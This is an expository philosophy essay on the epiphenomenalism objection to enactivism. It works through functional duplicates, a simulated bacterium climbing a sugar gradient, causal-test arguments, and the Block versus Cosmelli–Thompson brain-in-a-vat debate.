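# The epiphenomenalism objection to enactivism

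## What enactivists claim and what functional identity means

Enactivism is a family of views in the philosophy of mind and cognitive science. Enactivists hold that an agent's active engagement with its environment, rather than brain processes alone, constitutes its mind. Many also think that conscious experience, such as what it is like to see or touch a thing, depends on how the body interacts with that thing rather than on a picture of it inside the head. According to the epiphenomenalism objection, if a simulated agent would act, learn and report just as the living one does, then the body, or the consciousness that supposedly depends on it, seems to make no difference to what the agent does.

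The name "enactivism" comes from *The Embodied Mind* (1991), by Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch. Since then, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Enactivism*, the view has split into several versions. The two that matter most here disagree about which bodily activities are part of an experience.

### Seeing a tomato

When someone looks at a tomato, light reaches her eyes only from its near side, yet she seems to see a whole, three-dimensional tomato. Her experience is like seeing a tomato and also like seeing only part of one. *Perceptual Presence* takes this puzzle from the philosopher Alva Noë.

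One traditional answer is that her brain builds an inner model of the tomato and fills in the back she can't see. O'Regan and Noë (2001) rejected this in *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*. They argued that even if some brain process matched consciousness perfectly, one could still ask why any experience should accompany it. They proposed that seeing is the activity of exploring one's surroundings with a practical mastery of "sensorimotor contingencies", which Noë defines as patterns in how sensory change depends on movement.

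Seeing the tomato follows many such rules. If the viewer steps to the left, some of the hidden side comes into view and some of the near side drops out. If she leans in, the tomato looks bigger, and if she blinks, it disappears. Touch follows other rules. A hand can close round most of the tomato at once, and the lighting makes no difference. O'Regan and Noë think these differences in pattern make seeing and touching different senses. The viewer could not write the rules down, just as a cyclist could not write down how she keeps her balance. But *Action in Perception*, a review of Noë's 2004 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, explains that she implicitly grasps what would happen if she or the tomato moved. The review also describes Noë's claim that people who put on goggles that swap left and right are at first "experientially blind", because movement no longer changes their sensory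 stimulation in ways they understand.

Sensorimotor enactivism holds that perceptual experience consists in skilled mastery of how sensory input changes with movement. O'Regan and Noë add that a creature is aware only if it also uses this mastery in thought and planning, and they include speech among the uses. A driver deep in conversation, for example, adjusts to the red car ahead without noticing that it is red. So from the start, they connect experience to what an agent can do and say.

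Their own illustration of mastery was a missile guidance system. When the missile turns left, the image of the target shifts right, and the system corrects for it. Thompson, in *Sensorimotor subjectivity and the enactive approach to experience*, objects that knowledge needs a knower and that the missile has none, so an observer is merely attributing the knowledge to it. He says the missile lacks autonomy. The parts of an autonomous system depend on one another for their own production, and together they make the system a unit. The standard example is a living cell, whose chemistry builds the membrane that holds the chemistry together. Varela and the biologist Humberto Maturana called this self-production "autopoiesis", and autopoietic enactivism links mind to it.

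On this version, the viewer's engagement with the tomato starts at a more basic level than her eye movements. The tomato's chemistry is the same whoever looks at it, but the tomato is food only in relation to a body that must keep itself going. Thompson makes the same point about sugar and a bacterium. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) call the label for this version descriptive but potentially misleading, because the theory now rests on autonomy and has moved some way from autopoiesis as Maturana and Varela first described it. Supporters of the theory also don't have to credit every cell with feelings. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites one enactivist who denies that the view requires a bacterium to experience the value that things have for it.

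Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin developed another version, radical enactivism, which explains basic cognition by an organism's history of interaction with its environment. They don't appeal to the mediating knowledge of the sensorimotor version or the "sense-making" of the autopoietic version.

### Causal claims and constitutive claims

What you see changes when you move your head. *Sensorimotor Expectations and the Visual Field* calls it "uninterestingly true" that visual experience depends causally on the body in this way. Nearly everybody in the debate accepts this, including people who think experience happens entirely in the brain. In their view, when you step to the left and see a tomato from a new angle, the step is one event and the new visual experience is another, which the step helped to cause.

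Enactivists make a stronger claim than this, that bodily engagement is constitutive of experience, meaning it is part of what the experience is. In *Sensorimotor theory and enactivism*, Degenaar and O'Regan (2015) explain the difference with a stone bridge. Builders may need a scaffold to put up a certain kind of bridge, but the scaffold is not part of what the bridge is. Someone who makes only the causal claim treats the body like the scaffold, while an enactivist treats it like some of the stones.

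The analogy can mislead because stones are material. Degenaar and O'Regan use "constitutive" for what a thing consists in, which they distinguish from what it is materially composed of. If self-production is constitutive of perceptual consciousness in this sense, then it is logically impossible, not just biologically impossible, for anything to perceive consciously without producing itself. Autopoietic enactivists accept that consequence, but sensorimotor enactivists such as Degenaar and O'Regan do not. They allow that metabolism may turn out to be indispensable for acquiring perceptual skills, and still count it as scaffold.

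Writers on the embodied mind do not always make clear which claim they are making. In his critical paper *Embodiment, Consciousness, and Neurophenomenology*, Rupert calls phrases like "tied to" and "comes along with" metaphysically noncommittal. He gives the example of someone planning to build a chest of drawers. Her brain's routines for swinging a hammer may become active and shape her experience of planning. The thesis that their activity is identical to that experience is much stronger.

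A viewer who sits perfectly still seems to be a counterexample to the constitutive claim, since she sees the tomato without exploring anything. O'Regan and Noë reply, drawing on the neuroscientist Donald MacKay, that a perceiver exercises her mastery even when she is still. If you hold a bottle without moving your hand, after a while very little sensation comes from the skin, yet you still feel a bottle, because your brain is "tuned" to what would follow if the hand slid up to the neck or down to the label. This reply saves the claim from the counterexample, but it makes it much less obvious how much of the body an experience needs at the moment it occurs.

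The objection is to the constitutive claim that bodily engagement is part of experience. If that claim is true, a substitute for the body with the same effects on the brain removes part of the experience, even when the agent's behaviour does not change. Such a substitute raises no special puzzle if the body merely causes experience.

### Two thermostats

Saying that a substitute leaves everything else "the same" requires some care, as a comparison of two thermostats shows. Suppose both are in the same room and set to 20 degrees. One contains a strip of two metals that shrink at different rates as the room cools, so the strip bends until it touches a contact and closes the heater's circuit. The other has an electronic sensor and a battery-powered chip, which compares the sensor's reading with a stored number and closes the circuit when the reading falls below it. Are the two thermostats functionally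 identical?

A functional profile is the pattern of actual and possible causal relations among a system's inputs, internal states and outputs. A role is a position in that pattern, such as "the state that a cold room causes and that turns the heater on". The realizer is whatever physical state or process fills the role. It is a bent strip in one thermostat and a pattern of voltages in the other.

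How closely the profiles match depends on the grain, or how finely one describes the states. With room temperature as the only input and "heater on" or "heater off" as the only outputs, the two devices have the same profile. A finer description distinguishes them, since the chip might take a reading every thirty seconds, whereas the strip bends continuously. If the battery dies, the chip stops working while the strip carries on. This difference counts even if the battery never dies, because a functional profile covers what would happen as well as what does.

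The match depends equally on the boundary, meaning what counts as inside the system. If the boundary is the casing, the input is air temperature and the output is a switch position. If the boundary also includes the heater and the room, two thermostats of the same model can belong to systems with different profiles, because a draughty hall warms more slowly than a bedroom. If it includes only the chip, the input is a voltage from the sensor, and the metal strip has nothing comparable. The phrase "functionally identical" is therefore incomplete until someone specifies the grain and the boundary.

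The same holds for the woman and the tomato. At a very coarse grain, she has the same profile as any device that produces the word "tomato" when a tomato is in front of it. A finer profile includes what she would see from the left, in dimmer light, or with goggles on. If the boundary is drawn round her brain, signals from the optic nerve are inputs and signals to the muscles are outputs. The tomato is then outside the system, and so is half of the loop that interests a sensorimotor enactivist, the half in which moving the body changes what reaches the eye. To include the whole loop, the boundary has to enclose her, the table and the tomato.

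Enactivists allow that a sufficiently complete copy of a conscious being would be conscious. Degenaar and O'Regan, citing Thompson, assume this of a duplicate that matches the original in every structural, functional and behavioural detail. They then imagine a duplicate that is perfect except that its toenails do not grow. Nobody would deny that it is conscious for that reason. So only some bodily processes matter for consciousness, and enactivists disagree about whether metabolism is one of them. Sensorimotor enactivists think a copy can leave out metabolism as long as it keeps the perceptual skills and their expression in behaviour, while autopoietic enactivists think the copy's parts must keep producing one another.

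According to functionalism, a copy must have states that play the same roles as the original's, because being in a mental state means having a state that plays the right role. For a functionalist, pain is roughly the state that injury causes and that in turn causes wincing, complaints and efforts to make it stop. Neurons fill this role in humans, but something quite different could fill it elsewhere, just as the strip and the chip both fill the same role in the thermostats.

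Enactivists and functionalists may not have to be opponents. Degenaar and O'Regan distance the sensorimotor theory from computational functionalism, on which the relevant roles are steps in information processing. But Goncalves argues in a 2025 dissertation that autopoietic enactivism is itself a radical, biologically grounded form of functionalism. Wide functionalists also include the body and environment in the functional profile. If Goncalves is right, at least part of the dispute is over how finely to specify that profile and where to draw its boundary. An enactivist who thinks that life contributes something no functional profile could capture, however finely specified, has a harder case to make.

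### Simulation, and experience without effects

To simulate a process is to compute, step by step, the states it would pass through. A simulation of the metal-strip thermostat might store one number for the temperature of the room and another for the bend in the strip, and update both by rules from physics. When the simulated heater comes on, the first number rises, but the room where the computer sits gets no warmer, except from the computer's waste heat. When an agent is simulated, its body and surroundings are all computed states of a machine, including the eyes, the tomato and the step to the left. A robot that walks round a real tomato under a program's control is not a simulated agent in this sense. Grain matters here too, because a simulation matches its original only in the respects for which the programmer wrote rules. A model of the chip thermostat that leaves out the battery cannot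 show what happens when the battery dies.

Something is epiphenomenal when it has causes but no effects of the relevant kind. For consciousness, the relevant effects are those on what an agent does. An epiphenomenalist about consciousness therefore holds that brain and body produce experience, but experience does not influence action. The nineteenth-century biologist T. H. Huxley compared consciousness to the whistle of a steam locomotive. The engine's steam sounds the whistle, but the whistle does not help turn the wheels, though it may have other effects, such as startling animals.

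Most philosophers want to avoid this, largely because it would undermine our reports of experience. When the woman in the kitchen says that the tomato looks red and round, we assume that she says so at least partly because it looks that way to her. If her experience is epiphenomenal, it did not help cause her to say this. She would have made the same statement if the tomato had looked blue to her, or like nothing at all. Her report would then not be evidence of her experience in any ordinary way, and neither would anything that philosophers, including epiphenomenalists, have written about their own experience.

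Thompson insists that experience is "not an epiphenomenal side issue", but in context he means that the science of mind must study it carefully, which does not settle whether it has effects. Degenaar and O'Regan think his kind of enactivism is in some danger of implying that it has none. They imagine an artificial system with nearly the full range of human capacities. It walks, talks, responds to people's moods and even writes papers on the mystery of its conscious experience, but it runs on batteries and does not produce or repair itself. An autopoietic enactivist has to deny that this system perceives consciously. They argue that this denial separates consciousness from the abilities and the talk by which people learn to use the word. They admit that such a machine may be impossible. They also note that some philosophers, including Ned Block and David Chalmers, defend a notion of experience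 that can be separated from what a person does.

Their argument does not show that human experience is epiphenomenal. A bent strip turns on its heater even though a chip could have done the same. An autopoietic enactivist can likewise say that human reports come from experience, while the machine's identical reports come from circuitry alone. She will find it harder to explain how anyone who heard both reports could tell which one came from experience.

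## The objection, worked through with a bacterium and its simulation

Thompson's bacterium, which swims towards sugar, is a convenient test case for the objection because its method can be written down in two lines. *E. coli* and similar bacteria swim by rotating their flagella, thin filaments that push against the water. The cell keeps comparing the current sugar level around it with the level a moment ago. While the level is rising, the cell mostly carries on, and when the level is falling, it is more likely to tumble and set off in a new direction. The cell may well have no experience of any of this, and the example only shows how the objection works, without assuming that bacteria are conscious.

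### One rule, two cells

In this example, the cell is in a narrow tube with more sugar toward the top. At each step it moves one unit, up or down. The chance that it reverses before its next step is 0.1 if the sugar concentration around it has just risen and 0.5 if it has just fallen.

The cell has a 0.1 chance of reversing after each upward step and a 0.5 chance after each downward step, so an upward run lasts 1/0.1 = 10 steps on average and a downward run lasts 1/0.5 = 2 steps. The runs alternate, so over time 10/12 = 5/6 of the cell's steps are upward. Its average upward drift is 5/6 − 1/6 = 2/3 of a unit per step, so after 3,000 steps it will be roughly 2,000 units up the tube. In general, if *p* is the chance of reversing after a rise and *q* the chance after a fall, the drift is (*q* − *p*)/(*q* + *p*). If *p* and *q* were equal, the cell would still move up and down, but its average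 drift would be zero.

The simulated cell is a short program that stores a position, a direction and a list of sugar levels. At each step it changes the position by one in the stored direction, looks up the sugar level there, and compares it with the previous level. It then reverses the direction with a chance of 0.1 if the level rose or 0.5 if it fell. No water or sugar is involved, and nothing rotates. The simulated cell drifts upward by 2/3 of a simulated unit per step, for the same arithmetical reason as the living cell. The two also match in situations that never come up, since both would head down if the sugar were at the bottom. Described in terms of steps, reversals, and rises and falls in sugar, they have the same functional profile.

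Now suppose an experimenter interferes with them.

| What the experimenter does | Drift of living cell | Drift of simulated cell |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Raises the chance of reversing after a rise from 0.1 to 0.3, in both | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Disables the living cell's flagella | 0 | 2/3 |

Changing the rule slows both cells equally, because upward runs now average only 3⅓ steps. Disabling the flagella stops the living cell but doesn't affect the simulated one, although deleting the line of code that updates its position would stop it too. A fourth experiment, which amounts to moving from the first column of results to the second, replaces the flagella with a computed update and keeps the rule fixed. The drift is still 2/3. The epiphenomenalism objection depends on how much one can conclude from that replacement.

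### The argument step by step

To turn this into an argument about consciousness, we need a conscious agent. We can use the woman looking at the tomato and imagine a simulated woman who steps to the left when she does, learns to pick out ripe tomatoes as quickly, and, like her, says that the tomato looks red.

1. A functional duplicate is possible. A simulated agent could have the same functional profile as a living, conscious one, at a grain fine enough to cover everything the living agent does, learns and reports.
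2. According to enactivism, the duplicate is not conscious, because it lacks the bodily engagement that partly constitutes consciousness.
3. The profile that the two agents share explains everything that either of them does, learns or reports.
4. So whatever the living agent has and the duplicate lacks makes no difference to what the living agent does.

This argument is a reconstruction, since nobody seems to have published it in exactly this form. The closest thing to it is probably a thought experiment by Manzotti (2019), in *Embodied AI beyond Embodied Cognition and Enactivism*. He compares two devices much like the two thermostats. One is James Watt's governor, which uses spinning iron balls to keep a steam engine at a steady speed, and the other is an electronic controller that does the same job. Manzotti thinks both carry out the same functional loop, and sees no reason why the loop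 should matter more to a mind when it consists of moving iron, or of limbs and objects, than when it consists of circuitry. He then imagines a computer simulating an agent's whole body and its surroundings. A functionalist can treat the simulated agent and the original alike. An enactivist who thinks the real body is constitutive has to say that they differ and explain how she avoids epiphenomenalism, since the two are functionally equivalent by definition.

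Manzotti thinks that an experience of an apple is identical with the apple, as it exists relative to the perceiver's body. He presses the dilemma partly to make room for that view, not to defend functionalism. One can accept the dilemma without accepting his view.

The argument resembles the better-known one about philosophical zombies, which are exact physical copies of people but have no consciousness. An enactivist can simply deny that zombies are possible. One of the referees of Manzotti's paper, whose reports the journal published, more or less did this, writing that on the enactive approach the same embodiment and organization would bring the same experience. Manzotti replies that this assumes what enactivists have to show. The simulated woman is harder to dismiss, because she differs physically from the original and the enactivist's own theory gives a reason to deny her consciousness.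 But the physical difference also gives the enactivist a possible reply that isn't available for zombies, since she lacks muscles, blood and much else that might help explain the difference in consciousness.

### The grounds for denying that the duplicate is conscious

*Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?* (2012) gives the reasoning behind the second premise. It describes consciousness as a life-regulation process of the body interacting with its environment. On this view a living body is one of the minimal requirements for consciousness. A simulated agent has no life to regulate, at least on the face of it, so it fails the requirement however well it behaves. (Enactivists who ask only for sensorimotor skill have less reason to accept the premise.)

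A theorist who draws the line there has to say what makes something a living body, or a movement an action, without appealing to the mind she is trying to explain. Manzotti and Chella (2018), in *Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Consciousness and the Intermediate Level Fallacy*, doubt that enactivists can do this. They argue that an object normally counts as a body only if it is the body of some subject, and that a movement counts as an action only if a subject performs it with intention and understanding, which requires the subject to be conscious already. They point out that a washing machine also reacts to what happens to it, takes things in, processes them, expels them and consumes energy. If we apply their challenge to the two cells, the theorist has to explain why the living one acts while the simulated one merely changes its numbers.

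Autopoietic enactivists answer that the living cell produces itself. This seems to break the circle, because it is a claim about chemistry that doesn't mention minds. But it doesn't address Manzotti and Chella's second complaint, which they call the "intermediate level fallacy". A theorist commits this fallacy by placing some level, such as action or information, between physics and consciousness without explaining why that level should produce experience. Even if they are right, their complaint is about explanation, and a theory could fail to explain why self-producing things are conscious and still be correct about which things are conscious.

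Others attack the enactivist claim that bodily activity is part of experience. If it isn't, an enactivist has no special reason to deny that the duplicate is conscious, and the puzzle doesn't arise. Sá Pereira, Souza Filho and Barcellos (2023), in *Brain Patterns Shaping Embodied Activities of Their Bodily Limbs*, try to show that it isn't with two cases about wine. Until 1994, Chilean growers took their Carménère vines for a kind of Merlot. Suppose that in 1993 a winemaker tastes a glass of each, rolls both round his mouth in the same way, and can't tell them apart. The wines differ chemically, so if one counts the wine as part of the interaction, he has interacted with his surroundings in two different ways and had the same experience. In the second case, a hostess keeps secretly refilling a guest's glass, and he drinks ten glasses but thinks he has drunk three. Each sip is an encounter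 with a different portion of wine, and he notices no difference.

These cases don't refute the claim that Sá Pereira and colleagues target, which is that there can be no difference in experience without a difference in bodily activity. The winemaker shows that there can be a difference in activity without a difference in experience, and an enactivist can accept that. Two baskets of shopping can come to the same total even though the total depends on what is in them. To refute the claim, they would need a case in which exactly the same activity comes with two different experiences. Their wines are a problem for an enactivist who holds that every difference in what the body interacts with comes with a difference in experience, but an enactivist doesn't need to hold that.

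### What counts as doing the same thing

The third premise holds only if we describe what agents do fairly loosely. The living cell ends up surrounded by sugar and eats some of it, while the simulated cell ends up with a larger number stored in memory and consumes no real sugar. The two do the same thing if "moving up the gradient" can include increasing a stored number, but not if it means moving through water.

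An objector can try to repair this by connecting the program to a tiny motorised bead that swims in the tube. The bead would climb at 2/3 of a unit per step and push water aside. But the system would then have something like a body, and at least some enactivists would be less sure that it lacked the relevant kind of engagement with its surroundings.

The objector can make the case more easily with speech than with swimming. Words on a screen are words whatever produced them, so the simulated woman's report literally matches the real woman's. Learning also transfers fairly well to a simulation, since a change in what someone can recognise is easy to describe without mentioning neurons. The objection is therefore most threatening for reports, which is also where people most want experience to have an effect.

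### An idle body and an idle consciousness

In step 4, "whatever the living agent has and the duplicate lacks" could mean her bodily interaction or her consciousness, and the argument looks quite different depending on which we pick.

Taken literally, the claim that the body is idle is false. The last row of the table shows that the living cell stops climbing when the experimenter disables the flagella. All the objector has shown about the body is that something else could take its place.

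Manzotti also has a shorter argument that the body is causally idle. He claims that constitution is itself epiphenomenal because it doesn't change what happens. Being part of something is indeed not a way of acting on it, but the parts can still have effects. The stones that constitute a bridge, for example, also hold up the traffic. If bodily engagement is part of experience, it can likewise have all the effects it would have had otherwise.

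The claim about consciousness is separate. Huxley thought that the body causes all action and that consciousness has no more effect on it than a steam whistle has on a locomotive's engine. A wide functionalist might instead say that the flesh is replaceable and that consciousness helps to guide action in both the living woman and her simulated duplicate, because both have the functional profile that determines consciousness.

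Even if bodily interaction is part of consciousness and moves the agent, an enactivist can't conclude from this alone that consciousness moves the agent, because the fact that the agent is conscious may not explain the movement. Suppose sixty guests standing in an old ballroom for a wedding make the floor sag. Their gathering is part of the wedding, and their weight bends the floor, but sixty people at an auction would have bent it just as much. The fact that it was a wedding therefore explains nothing about the sag.

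Froese and Taguchi (2019), in *The Problem of Meaning in AI and Robotics*, raise a worry of this kind while agreeing with much of enactivism. They accept that things have meaning for living beings because they have to keep themselves going and may fail. But they think the enactive approach has not shown how meaning as such could make a difference to behaviour. The bacterium's rule, for example, depends on whether the sugar has risen, not on whether sugar is good for the cell. If someone replaced the sugar with a molecule that fitted the same receptors but had no food value, the cell would swim up that gradient too, and real *E. coli* do swim towards some chemicals they can't use as food. One could answer that sugar's food value explains why bacteria have the rule, since ancestors that followed it ate better. I think that is right, but it gives food value a role only in the history of the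 rule, not in any particular step up the tube.

Another way to close the gap is to say that experience just is a process in the brain and body, so whatever the process does, experience does. In *Dynamical agents*, Dempsey and Shani (2009) argue in roughly this way that consciousness has effects. They reject all dualism between consciousness and the body and adopt a dynamical systems approach, which describes how the states of a system change together over time. If they are right, the wedding is a poor analogy, because experience would be more like the guests' weight than the occasion. Whether this answers the objection depends on what we mean by "making a difference".

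### Three tests

The first test is production, or what actually brings an effect about. In the tube, the flagella produce the effect by pushing on the water. In the computer, electrical changes replace one stored number with another. Neither process contributes to the other's result, so the simulated cell can't reduce what the flagella do. As with the bent strip and the chip, the flagella can do causal work even if something else could do the same job.

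Sá Pereira and colleagues make the same mistake when they discuss an experiment with two rats. One rat chose between two options by sight or touch while researchers transmitted samples of its brain activity to the second rat, which learned to make similar choices from those signals alone. Sá Pereira and colleagues conclude that no particular body constitutes the activity, because a second body can replace the first without affecting the activity. But a replaceable part is still a part, just as each stone in a bridge carries some of the load even though a mason could replace it.

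So the living body passes this test, and if Dempsey and Shani are right about what experience is, experience passes too. The exclusion argument is a bigger problem for someone who thinks that experience merely depends on the bodily process. According to that argument, the physical process already produces every effect, which leaves nothing for experience to cause.

The second test is difference-making. We change one thing, hold the rest fixed, and see whether the outcome changes. The answer depends on what we change it to. Replacing a working flagellum with a broken one reduces the drift from 2/3 to zero, but replacing it with a computed update that follows the same rule leaves the drift unchanged. The objector relies on the second comparison, and the enactivist can fairly ask why it should be the one that counts.

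The second comparison is also odd as an experiment. The programmer chose the computed update to give the same drift, so we already knew the result. If a mechanic replaces a car's petrol engine with an electric motor tuned to the same top speed, the unchanged speed shows that she tuned the motor well, not that the petrol engine had not been moving the car. The case of the simulated woman has the further problem that going from her to the original changes everything about her physical make-up, not just her consciousness.

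The third test comes from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, who proposed that a cause should be proportional to its effect, meaning no more specific than the effect requires. In his example, a pigeon trained to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet one. The scarlet color was enough to make it peck, but the pigeon would also have pecked at crimson, so the object's redness is a better candidate for the cause.

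The objector does much better on this test. If the effect is a drift of 2/3, the proportional cause is the pair of reversal chances. Adding that flagella carried out the rule is like adding that the red thing was scarlet. If consciousness requires a living body, as autopoietic enactivists believe, then a conscious agent must have the right profile in a living body, which is more than her behaviour requires. Yablo used proportionality to defend the mind's influence, because a mental state that many different brain states could realize may match its effects better than any one of those brain states does. This defence works well for functionalists, who think mental states can be realized in many ways, but it counts against anyone who thinks consciousness requires something more specific than behaviour does.

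A property can fail this test without being causally idle, because the object in front of the pigeon was red by being scarlet. The verdict also depends on which effect we are explaining. If we want to know why this cell moved through this water and consumed this sugar, the flagella are a necessary detail, and a rule that could also have been running on a computer is too general to be the explanation.

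### The version that survives

The simplest form of the objection, that consciousness does nothing because an unconscious agent could have done the same, is a bad argument. A better one is available to anybody who accepts the first three premises:

*If we hold an agent's functional profile fixed, then whether the agent is conscious makes no difference to anything it does, learns or reports.*

This claim is compatible with the woman's experience having helped to produce her words. But it implies that her being conscious doesn't explain why she said that the tomato looks red rather than saying something else, or nothing, since the profile would have led to those words anyway. The claim is weaker than Huxley's but still uncomfortable, because it makes her reports no better as evidence of experience than the duplicate's.

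I doubt that an appeal to evolution defeats the surviving version of the objection. Manzotti and Chella say that if consciousness were epiphenomenal, this would contradict the selective advantage it seems to provide. But natural selection can only act on organisms that exist, and living bacteria never had to compete with simulated ones. If living bodies were the only things in nature that could have the useful profile, selection for that profile would have favoured living bodies and any consciousness that came with them, even if the consciousness itself gave no advantage.

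### Which premise each reply denies

Two replies deny the first premise. One is that anything able to keep a bodiless brain working normally would have to do so much of a body's job that it would count as a body, so no functional duplicate lacks a body. The other is that simulations aren't functionally identical to what they simulate, or not at the level of detail that matters. A referee of Manzotti's paper argued that two systems that match under an abstract description may differ under a more detailed one. If the simulation always leaves out some smaller level of detail, the referee added, it could behave differently in circumstances that haven't arisen.

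One reply is to deny the second premise and say that the simulated agent is conscious too, because it has a simulated body that engages with simulated surroundings. Another referee came close to this, objecting that simulating the entire process would only replace the original embodiment with an artificial one. The reply completely removes the puzzle about idle consciousness, but an enactivist who insists on a living body cannot use it.

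Autopoietic enactivists can object to the third premise by saying that staying alive is one of the things an agent does, and that a computer simulating self-production may not be producing itself. Other philosophers object that the shared profile leaves out each system's causal structure, meaning how its physical parts constrain one another, and that this structure explains how the system gets anything done.

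One can also accept all three premises and deny that step 4 follows. On this reply, a particular physical process caused the woman to speak, her experience was that process or part of it, and it doesn't matter that a different process could have led to the same words. This answers the charge that her consciousness does nothing, but it doesn't answer the surviving version of the objection, because she would still have said the same thing if a process without experience had replaced it.

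## The brain in a vat and whether a functional copy needs a body

The simulated woman has no biological parts. In an older thought experiment, surgeons keep only her brain. They float it in a vat of nutrients and wire its nerve endings to a computer, which sends the same electrical impulses that her eyes, skin and organs would have sent.

Philosophers have mostly used this story to ask how anyone can know she isn't a brain in a vat. It also bears on whether the body is part of experience. If the brain goes through the same states in the vat as it would have in the kitchen, it sends the same commands to step to the left and to say that the tomato looks red. Many people think it would have the same experience too, in which case the rest of her body was never part of the experience. An enactivist who thinks the brain in the vat experiences nothing has to explain what difference the missing experience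 makes, since the commands are the same.

### Block's criticism of Noë

Noë argued that only a creature with a body like ours could perceive as we do, because perceiving is an exercise of bodily skills. *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?* quotes Ned Block's reply, from a 2005 review, that Noë had confused what causes an experience with what constitutes it. In Block's view, turning the head changes what a person sees only by changing the state of the brain, and anything else that produced that state would produce the same experience.

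Block states his view in terms of supervenience. An experience supervenes on something if the experience can't differ unless that thing differs too. Block and Noë disagree about the smallest supervenience base that is enough for the experience. Noë includes the active body, while Block includes nothing outside the brain. Block accepts that if randomly moving particles happened to form a lone brain in the right state, its experience would feel just like the woman's, though it wouldn't be about a tomato.

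He doesn't think that a small patch of brain could do this alone. He distinguishes what he calls the core, the activity that makes an experience one of red rather than green, from the wider brain activity needed for any experience at all. Both sides agree that the brain also normally needs a blood supply and much else, but they disagree about whether any of that is part of what realizes the experience or all just background.

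### What the vat would have to supply

Cosmelli and Thompson (2010), in *Embodiment or Envatment?*, ask what the surgeons would actually have to build.

The vat would first need to supply the brain with energy. The brain makes up about 2 percent of the body's mass but uses about 20 percent of the energy the body gets from oxygen. The vat would also have to vary the supply from area to area, because blood flow has to rise wherever neurons become more active. (Brain scanners such as fMRI machines rely on this link.) When the woman's visual areas start processing the tomato, the vat has to send more blood to those areas.

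The vat also has to regulate the brain's chemistry. For example, the brain partly controls its own glucose supply by acting on other organs. It prompts the adrenal glands to release cortisol and adrenaline, while the pancreas releases less insulin and muscle and fat take up less glucose. This leaves more glucose in the blood, and the cortisol acts on receptors in the brain, which adjusts the system in turn. Similar loops control salts and water. The vat needs a substitute for each loop, and the brain has to be able to operate it. The brain and the vat therefore have to regulate each other, so the surgeons can't simply control the brain from outside.

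Finally, the vat has to supply input that responds to the brain's output. Suppose the woman makes three glances a second, and each could go to any of ten places. There are then 10³⁰ possible sequences of glances in ten seconds, far too many to record in advance. The computer has to wait for each command to the eyes and then work out the signal that every fibre of the optic nerve would carry if the eyes had moved. In 1991, the philosopher Daniel Dennett considered the engineering and thought that even the fastest computer couldn't do this. The stimulation also changes what the brain needs from its life support, so the computer and the life support have to work together.

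Cosmelli and Thompson conclude that the builders would have to give the brain real sense organs and limbs, or artificial equivalents, and let it control them. These and a self-regulating life-support system would together make the vat a surrogate body. They offer this as a null hypothesis, to be kept until somebody shows that it is false. By a "body" they mean a system that keeps itself going by regulating the matter and energy passing through it and controls its own sensory and motor contact with the world. Their later paper, *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?*, adds that such a body need not be made of the same materials as ours, provided that its functional organization is similar enough.

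### What the physiology shows

The findings about blood and glucose are good evidence that a living brain needs a supply that responds to it. Cosmelli and Thompson also argue that the body does more than carry out the brain's commands, and cite work on *Aplysia*, a sea slug. Brezina, Horn and Weiss built a realistic model of the muscles and nerves it uses to feed. The nervous system's commands were somewhat random, and the muscles responded slowly, in ways that depended on what they had just been doing. The slug fed best only when the two worked together. This suggests that muscles help control behaviour, but it doesn't show that they play a similar part in experience.

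Cosmelli and Thompson also cite an experiment in which researchers let infant ferrets hear through the "virtual ears" of mature animals. The results suggested that as ferrets grow up, the changes in how their auditory cortex codes the location of sounds come entirely from changes outside the nervous system, in structures such as the ears. Cosmelli and Thompson correctly infer that the choice of sense organs for the vat matters. But the experiment helps their opponents at least as much, because the mature ears were virtual. The ears mattered because of their effect on the sound, and a computed substitute could produce that effect.

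They also cite an estimate that the brain spends no more than 1 percent of its energy on dealing with the environment. They take this to mean that its main task is to maintain its own activity, which depends on the body. But the estimate only measures energy use, and dealing with the environment could be the brain's main task even if it uses little energy.

The evidence that bears most directly on consciousness comes from the neuroscientists Antonio Damasio and Jaak Panksepp, who think a basic sense of self arises as the brain monitors and regulates the body. They give a large role to the brainstem and midbrain, and damage to the midbrain can leave a person in a coma. Block can accept this because these structures are inside the skull. He would have to give up his view only if the organs they regulate were also part of the experience.

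### Whether needing a body makes it part of experience

Block can reply that the brain may need the surrogate body to keep working, but that this doesn't make the body part of experience.

Venieri (2015), in *Embodied mind and phenomenal consciousness*, defends Block's side, arguing roughly that the brain's connections with the body and the world are causal, so in theory something else could supply the same input. She also notes that the philosopher Andy Clark accepts the point about surrogate bodies and still thinks consciousness is in the head.

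Clark's reason is that experience may require groups of neurons to fire together to within a few thousandths of a second, and he thinks the rest of the body is too slow to take part in this. *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?* replies that light gets through the lens of the eye much faster than the brain can respond to it. Even if experience requires fast brain activity, that doesn't show that such activity is enough for it.

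An enactivist can say that the body is to experience what water is to swimming. Swimming involves pushing against water, so the water is part of swimming and doesn't just support it. The same paper uses the example of a stomach. If a stomach outside the body went through all its usual states, it still wouldn't be digesting anything. The example makes the enactive view easy to grasp but gives no independent reason to believe it, because everybody already agrees that digestion happens to food, while whether experience involves anything outside the brain is the point in dispute.

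The main argument for including the body draws on the philosopher Susan Hurley. To show that the body isn't part of experience, we would have to take it away while keeping the brain's activity the same. If the brain can only keep working normally when it is connected to another body, we can't make this comparison. According to *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?*, brain and body are therefore explanatorily inseparable, which is a good reason to think that both are part of what realizes consciousness.

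Venieri answers that a disembodied brain is still conceivable, however hard it would be to build. The paper responds that we can learn almost nothing from conceivability about how to explain consciousness in actual organisms. It also isn't clear what we are supposed to conceive of, since "the brain" could mean only neurons, or also the glial cells that surround them and the immune cells that interact with them. This is a reasonable complaint about the thought experiment, but Block was asking what experience is made of, and a difficulty in explaining experience doesn't settle that question.

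The paper concedes that experience may still supervene on the brain. The tilt of a seesaw supervenes on the height of its left end, since we can work out the tilt from that height. But to explain the tilt, we have to mention the riders at both ends. Likewise, a given brain state might always come with the same experience, even though neuroscientists can't explain the experience without mentioning the body.

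However, explanatory inseparability doesn't prove that the body is part of experience. The heart and lungs depend on each other so closely that we can't say much about how one keeps working without mentioning the other. But blood picks up oxygen in the lungs, not the heart. Doctors can keep some patients awake while a machine outside the body oxygenates their blood. Cosmelli and Thompson would expect this, since the machine does the lungs' job, but it suggests that no one organ is indispensable merely because the brain normally depends on it.

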